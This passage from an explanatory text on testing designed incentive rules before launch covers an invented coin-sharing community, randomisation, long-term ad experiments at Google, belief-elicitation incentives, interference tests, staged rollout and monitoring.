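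The most dependable solution is to add randomness. If the planner randomly raises or lowers each prediction by 1 coin, the two groups' predictions will be 2 coins apart. Players with the same x will differ by 1 coin on average between the groups, so the effect is 0.5 per coin. The estimate is valid only for predictions that each kind of player had some chance of receiving. Björkegren and colleagues used random weekly rewards in Kenya for the same purpose with a scoring rule.

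Analysts can also identify the effect of predictions without randomness if the prediction formula is more complex than the direct effect of past behaviour. Suppose the prediction p is 0.1x², where x is past behaviour, and analysts know that the direct effect of x is a straight line. If the data follow 1 + 0.4x + 0.05x², the curve can only come from the predictions, and dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives their correct effect of 0.5. But if past behaviour also had a curved direct effect, this estimate would wrongly include it.

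The designer can also measure the effect of a prediction when the planner uses a cutoff to label people "low" or "high" contributors. People just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical, so a jump in later contributions between the two groups reveals the effect of the label. To apply that estimate to people far from the cutoff, the designer has to assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

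Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census data with simulated effects. Including the old predictions as an input made forecasts for a new formula worse when a fixed linear formula had produced those predictions. Including them improved the forecasts once any of the three conditions held, and even a small amount of noise in the predictions was enough. The test works only if the institution has kept a record of its predictions, which public datasets rarely include.

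In the community, the simplest experiment varies the threshold. The designer randomly assigns each group a threshold of 4, 5 or 6 coins. If average contributions in the first game are 6.8, 7 and 7.2 coins, they rise by 0.2 coins for each coin added to the threshold. If they are 4.1, 5 and 5.9 coins by the third game, they now rise by 0.9 coins for each added coin, probably because players have found out where the threshold is. The designer can use these figures for a threshold of 5.5, but has little reason to trust them for a threshold of 9, which might make people stop giving altogether.

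Randomising can be unacceptable or illegal. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that regulation currently rules out random interest rates for loan applicants. Their analysis assumes that predictions leave people's features unchanged and that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else, so it leaves out gaming and most effects on groups.

### Performative power on a live search engine

Randomised experiments can also measure how strongly a rule already in use affects people. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in an outcome that it could cause by switching from its current algorithm to an available alternative. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured it for web search in *An engine not a camera*. Their motive was an antitrust case in which the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service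 in search results.

The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter, which did not need Google's cooperation. For each search, it randomly swapped two results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or left the page alone before the page became visible. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for users to notice. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 recorded clicks, almost 99% of them on Google, and 45,625 remained after data cleaning.

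Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it received 24%, a loss of 44%. When the extension swapped it with the third result, its share fell by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. The top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with shopping boxes and advertisements than it would have received at the top of a page without them.

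In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that learned only from its own clicks would get little evidence for changing any of them, even the ones the researchers had scrambled. Google's order did contain some information about relevance, because the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

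These figures describe immediate responses. The extension drew a new arrangement for each search, and the analysis assumes that one altered page does not affect how the person treats the next. If Google put worse results first for a year, people might learn to scroll further down, and this experiment could not detect that. The researchers had also contacted the volunteers personally, and the volunteers knew what the study was for. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of clicks in case awareness of the study had influenced them.

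### Long exposure and a return to the old rule

A test can detect adaptation only if the same people live under the rule for a while. In the invented community, new players give 7 coins in their first game under the new rule and 5 in their third. The old rule's figure is 6.8 coins, so a designer who stopped after the first game would adopt the new rule. As in Koster and colleagues' repeated common-pool games, the first game is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Here it is also misleading about the direction, since by the third game players give less than under the old rule.

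The fall from 7 to 5 might have happened because the third game took place just before payday, not because of the rule. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google deals with this problem. One group of users sees a new version of the advertising system for months. Each day, Google also shows the new version to a different random sample of users who normally see the old one. Both groups see the same thing on the same day, so any difference in how they behave comes from their earlier exposure. The community's designer can copy this by recruiting new players for the day of the third game. Experience explains the whole fall if the new players give 7 coins, but only half of it if they give 6.

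*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on long-term effects in online experiments, recommends running an experiment long enough to see the trend in users' learning and then extrapolating it. Across ten changes to Google's advertising system, Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If contributions in the community were 7, 5.8 and 5 coins, the second fall would be two-thirds of the first, and if that ratio held, contributions would settle at 3.4. Three points are very few for such a forecast, but waiting for more is slow, since a typical study at Google lasts about three months.

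To test for carry-over, the designer puts the players back under the old rule after the third game and compares them with a group that has played under it all along. Google uses the same method and calls this stage a post-period. Both groups now face the same conditions, so any difference between them must come from their earlier experience, chance, or differences in who dropped out.

In their fourth game, the returning players give 5.5 coins and the comparison group gives 6.5. Without the comparison group, the designer might have compared the returning players with the 6.8 coins that people give in their first game under the old rule, and so counted 0.3 coins of ordinary decline as carry-over.

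| Comparison | Difference | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Clones' forecast (8) and first game (7) | 1 coin | Extrapolation error |
| First game (7) and third game (5) | 2 coins | Adaptation |
| Comparison group (6.5) and returning players (5.5), both under the old rule | 1 coin | Carry-over |

The forecast for the third game was wrong by 3 coins, the sum of extrapolation error and adaptation. That total excludes the one coin of carry-over because carry-over is a cost that remains after the rule is gone.

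Lin et al. (2024) asked some people to install an ad-blocker and others to remove theirs. After the experiment ended, people in both groups were more likely than their respective controls to keep the change, and the effect was larger for those who had installed one. If people had just been too lazy to switch back, the effects should have been similar, so Lin et al. conclude that something about the experience of blocking ads also mattered. It would help to test both directions in the community too, by moving some players from the new rule to the old one and others from the old rule to the new one. This would show whether carry-over is equally strong in both directions. Falk and colleagues similarly introduced the minimum wage in half their sessions and removed it in the other half.

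### Why the split is only approximate

The calculation treats the first game as players' initial response to the rules, but players can learn a lot in ten rounds. Suppose they start at 7.6 coins in the first round and fall steadily to 6.4 in the last, which gives the average of 7. If the clones predicted 8 in every round, their average error was 1 coin. Only 0.4 coins of that error was present in the first round, and the other 0.6 appeared as players learned.

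When players have to work out the rule from their payouts, their first choice cannot be a response to it because they have not received any payouts yet. By the time they have seen enough payouts to respond, they have also begun to adapt. Explaining the rule in advance makes the first choice more informative, but players may behave differently when the rule is explained than when it is hidden.

The designer can give the clones the real record of a game up to each round and have them predict only the next choice, so that early mistakes can't accumulate. The designer can also compare moments in the first and third games when players had seen nearly the same contributions and payouts up to that point in the game. If people gave 7 coins at such moments in the first game and 5 in the third, the way they respond to what they have seen changed between games.

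Adaptation and carry-over may also overlap. Players who had only learned how the new rule works should go back to giving 6.5 coins when it ends, because the threshold no longer exists. They give 5.5, so up to one coin of the fall under the new rule may reflect a more lasting change. Perhaps 5 coins has come to seem a normal amount to give, or players now expect less of one another. The designer of a sharing rule needs to know which it is, because a clearer explanation might correct an expectation but would probably do little to change a norm.

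### Explaining the rule and paying people to beat it

The designer can tell how much of the adaptation comes from discovering how the rule works by having some groups read an explanation of it and others not. Suppose players who have read about the threshold give 5.2 coins in their very first game. Then the slow fall in the other groups came mostly from players discovering the rule, and making the rule public would produce the same fall almost at once. If the informed players instead give 7 coins at first and 5 by the third game, their giving fell even though they knew the rule from the start, and the cause may be what they have seen other players do. This test adds little work, since it only divides participants who would be playing anyway.

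Explaining a well-designed rule can also make it work worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a method of paying people to say honestly how likely they think an event is. Their report determines their chance of winning a prize, and in theory a truthful report gives them the best chance. In the standard version, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has a 79% chance of the prize after reporting 70% and a 75% chance after reporting 50%. When participants received full information about these incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

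*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022) derives two minimum requirements from this. First, information about a rule's incentives should not move people further from the intended behaviour. Second, when people choose directly between the possible payoffs, with the rest of the task removed, most should pick the one that is best according to theory. The payment method failed both requirements. A later review by the same researchers, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), distinguishes indirect tests, which examine behaviour within a mechanism, from direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives.

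A direct test of the community's rule would show players what they would earn in a round if the other three gave 8 coins each:

| Coins given | Earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 13.6 |

If most people choose to give 5 coins in this test but give 7 in the game, they either have not worked out the incentives or care about something besides their own earnings. An average can hide a lot of variation in such tests. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites the Kenyan trial, where responses varied widely even among people who could see the formula.

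The designer can also look for loopholes by offering a prize to whoever earns the most under the rule. A few dozen determined players may find in an afternoon what ordinary players would take months to discover. In the community, they would soon settle on giving 5 coins, because a player who gives less loses the whole share and one who gives more gets back only 0.4 of each extra coin. This casts doubt on the earlier extrapolation to 3.4 coins. Contributions may well stop falling at about 5, unless players lose interest or become angry with the rule.

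An artificial player trained by reinforcement learning can do the same job. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this kind of attack to the small, deliberate changes to a picture that can fool an image classifier. They mention a network that other researchers trained, through repeated rounds of data collection and imitation, to undermine people's decisions in a simple choice task. An artificial player can try millions of strategies, but if it practises against clones, some of the strategies it finds will work only on clones, so the best ones need to be tested against people.

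Neither method shows how many people will exploit the rule. Prize-seekers have been told to care about winning, so their results are closer to a worst case for selfish adaptation than to a forecast. These results also provide no information about carry-over or about people who would find the rule insulting.

### Covering different shares of a community

All these tests could succeed in a small group and still miss effects that appear only when the rules cover most people. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. In a LinkedIn example from *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022), the measured benefit of a marketplace change shrank as a larger share of participants received it. A likely reason is that an advantage over rivals disappears when the rivals get it too. In a social network,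 the effect often grows instead, for example because people comment more when their friends do.

Their test looks at people whose own treatment stayed the same while coverage increased around them:

1. Select a random set of these people and calculate how much each person's outcome changed between two stages.
2. Measure how well the change is predicted by their exposure to others, such as the number of their friends who received the new version.
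3. Shuffle the treatments among everyone else many times and repeat the measurement each time.

If the real association is stronger than in 95% of the shuffled versions, interference is probably present. The designer doesn't have to know how the interference works. A poor guess about which contacts matter makes the test less likely to find an effect, but doesn't produce more false alarms. LinkedIn runs this kind of screening on all its marketplace experiments.

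Increasing coverage takes time, so the effect of an outside event during that period can be mistaken for an effect of coverage. One of the tests Han and colleagues propose deals with this by assuming that time affects everyone equally. A designer with enough separate communities can avoid this assumption by giving them different levels of coverage at the same time.

In the invented case, suppose the new rule covers 10% of players in some neighbourhoods, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. In their first game under the rule, players contribute an average of 7, 6.2 and 5.3 coins respectively. Those in the 90% neighbourhoods have probably heard from neighbours that 5 coins is enough. A pilot at 10% coverage would record a first-game error of 1 coin, but the error at launch would be nearly 3. The pilot would also suggest that contributions take several games to fall.

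This is the most expensive test, because each neighbourhood counts as roughly one observation however many people live there. With only two neighbourhoods at each coverage level, one unusual neighbourhood could produce the whole pattern. If behaviour shifts from one equilibrium to another at 95% coverage, a pilot that stops at 90% will not reveal the shift.

### What a pilot cannot show

A norm may take years to form or decay, so no pilot of reasonable length can rule out a change that has not started yet. Collis argues in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that an ideal experiment on advertising would run for a long time because users may be slow to adjust. The study could compare users over nine years only because Facebook had already kept some of them in a separate group. A government that wants to know whether a tax will change what the next generation considers fair has no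 comparable group to study.

Pilots also start with a fixed set of people, while a permanent rule can attract some and drive out others. Suppose a fifth of the community's players give only 1 coin in the third game and the rest give 6, for an average of 5. If the low givers quit before that game because the rule pays them nothing, the designer will record an average of 6 and miss half of the fall. Recording who leaves and how they behaved beforehand reduces this error. Predicting who would join a permanent scheme is harder, because those people are not in the pilot. The pilot may also leave out other people who matter. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment on Google's users does not capture how advertisers and publishers respond.

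Participants usually know that a trial will end. Someone who expects a sharing rule to last a month has little reason to study it closely, move house or form a group to exploit it. They may also respond more strongly than they would to a permanent rule, like firms offered a temporary investment tax credit. Designers can partly address this by running trials of different lengths and telling each group truthfully how long its trial will last. If people who expect three months behave differently from people who expect two years, the designer has evidence that duration affects behaviour, and some idea of how. Hiding the end date avoids the problem only until someone asks, and it raises ethical concerns.

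### Stopping, staged release and monitoring

There is no agreed threshold at which a designer should abandon a rule, but it is easier to set one before the results come in. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early account of the Kenyan trial, reports that the researchers registered their plan of analysis in advance. The community's designer could commit to stopping in any of these cases:

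- The typical error on withheld rules is larger than the forecast gain.
- The gain over the comparison group has disappeared by the last game.
- Players who return to the old rule do worse than those who never left it.
- Paid testers find a strategy that benefits them and leaves everyone else worse off than under the old rule.

The new rule passes the first of these tests, because the error of 0.8 coins is smaller than the forecast gain of 1.2. It fails the second, because players give 5 coins in the third game while the comparison group gives about 6.5. It also fails the third, which is arguably more serious, because withdrawing the rule does not undo the damage. A designer who suspects carry-over should therefore keep even the pilot small. Visible harm to participants is another reason to stop. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt report that an experiment on Bing in the European Commission's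 investigation ended after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse.

A rule that passes can go to a small share of people first and then to more. Technology companies already do this, but Han and colleagues note that the companies often analyse only the most statistically powerful stage, which discards the comparison between stages that could reveal interference. The stages also need to be long enough for people to adapt. A few days will expose a software fault, but the studies at Google suggest allowing months for this. The rule itself can also change in stages. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang recommend using models of people's responses only for small updates, close to the rule that produced the data. HCMD-zero's short training cycles followed the same principle.

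For now, this advice is mostly about preparation. Tacchetti and colleagues describe AI-designed mechanisms as largely proofs of concept, and say the researchers who build them do not consider them ready for real use, especially in areas such as redistribution and public health.

After launch, the most useful safeguard is a small group that stays under the old rule, like Facebook's. It lets the designer measure effects that appear too slowly for a pilot to detect. However, some people miss out on a better rule, which may be hard to justify for a tax. The group also becomes a less accurate guide to behaviour under the old rule over time, since its members live among people under the new one. The designer can also compare newcomers with long-standing participants, and should keep a record of every version of the rule and every prediction it made about people.

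Writing down the forecast before launch also helps, because it makes a failure harder to explain away. Keane and Wolpin recall that Daniel McFadden estimated demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system before it opened, then compared the forecast with how many people used it.

Monitoring is useful only if the designer is willing to change the rule. Hohnhold and colleagues report that short experiments at Google could support the view that more ads bring in more money, but longer studies found that people who saw more poor ads became less inclined to click on any ad. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to allow for this. Over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.
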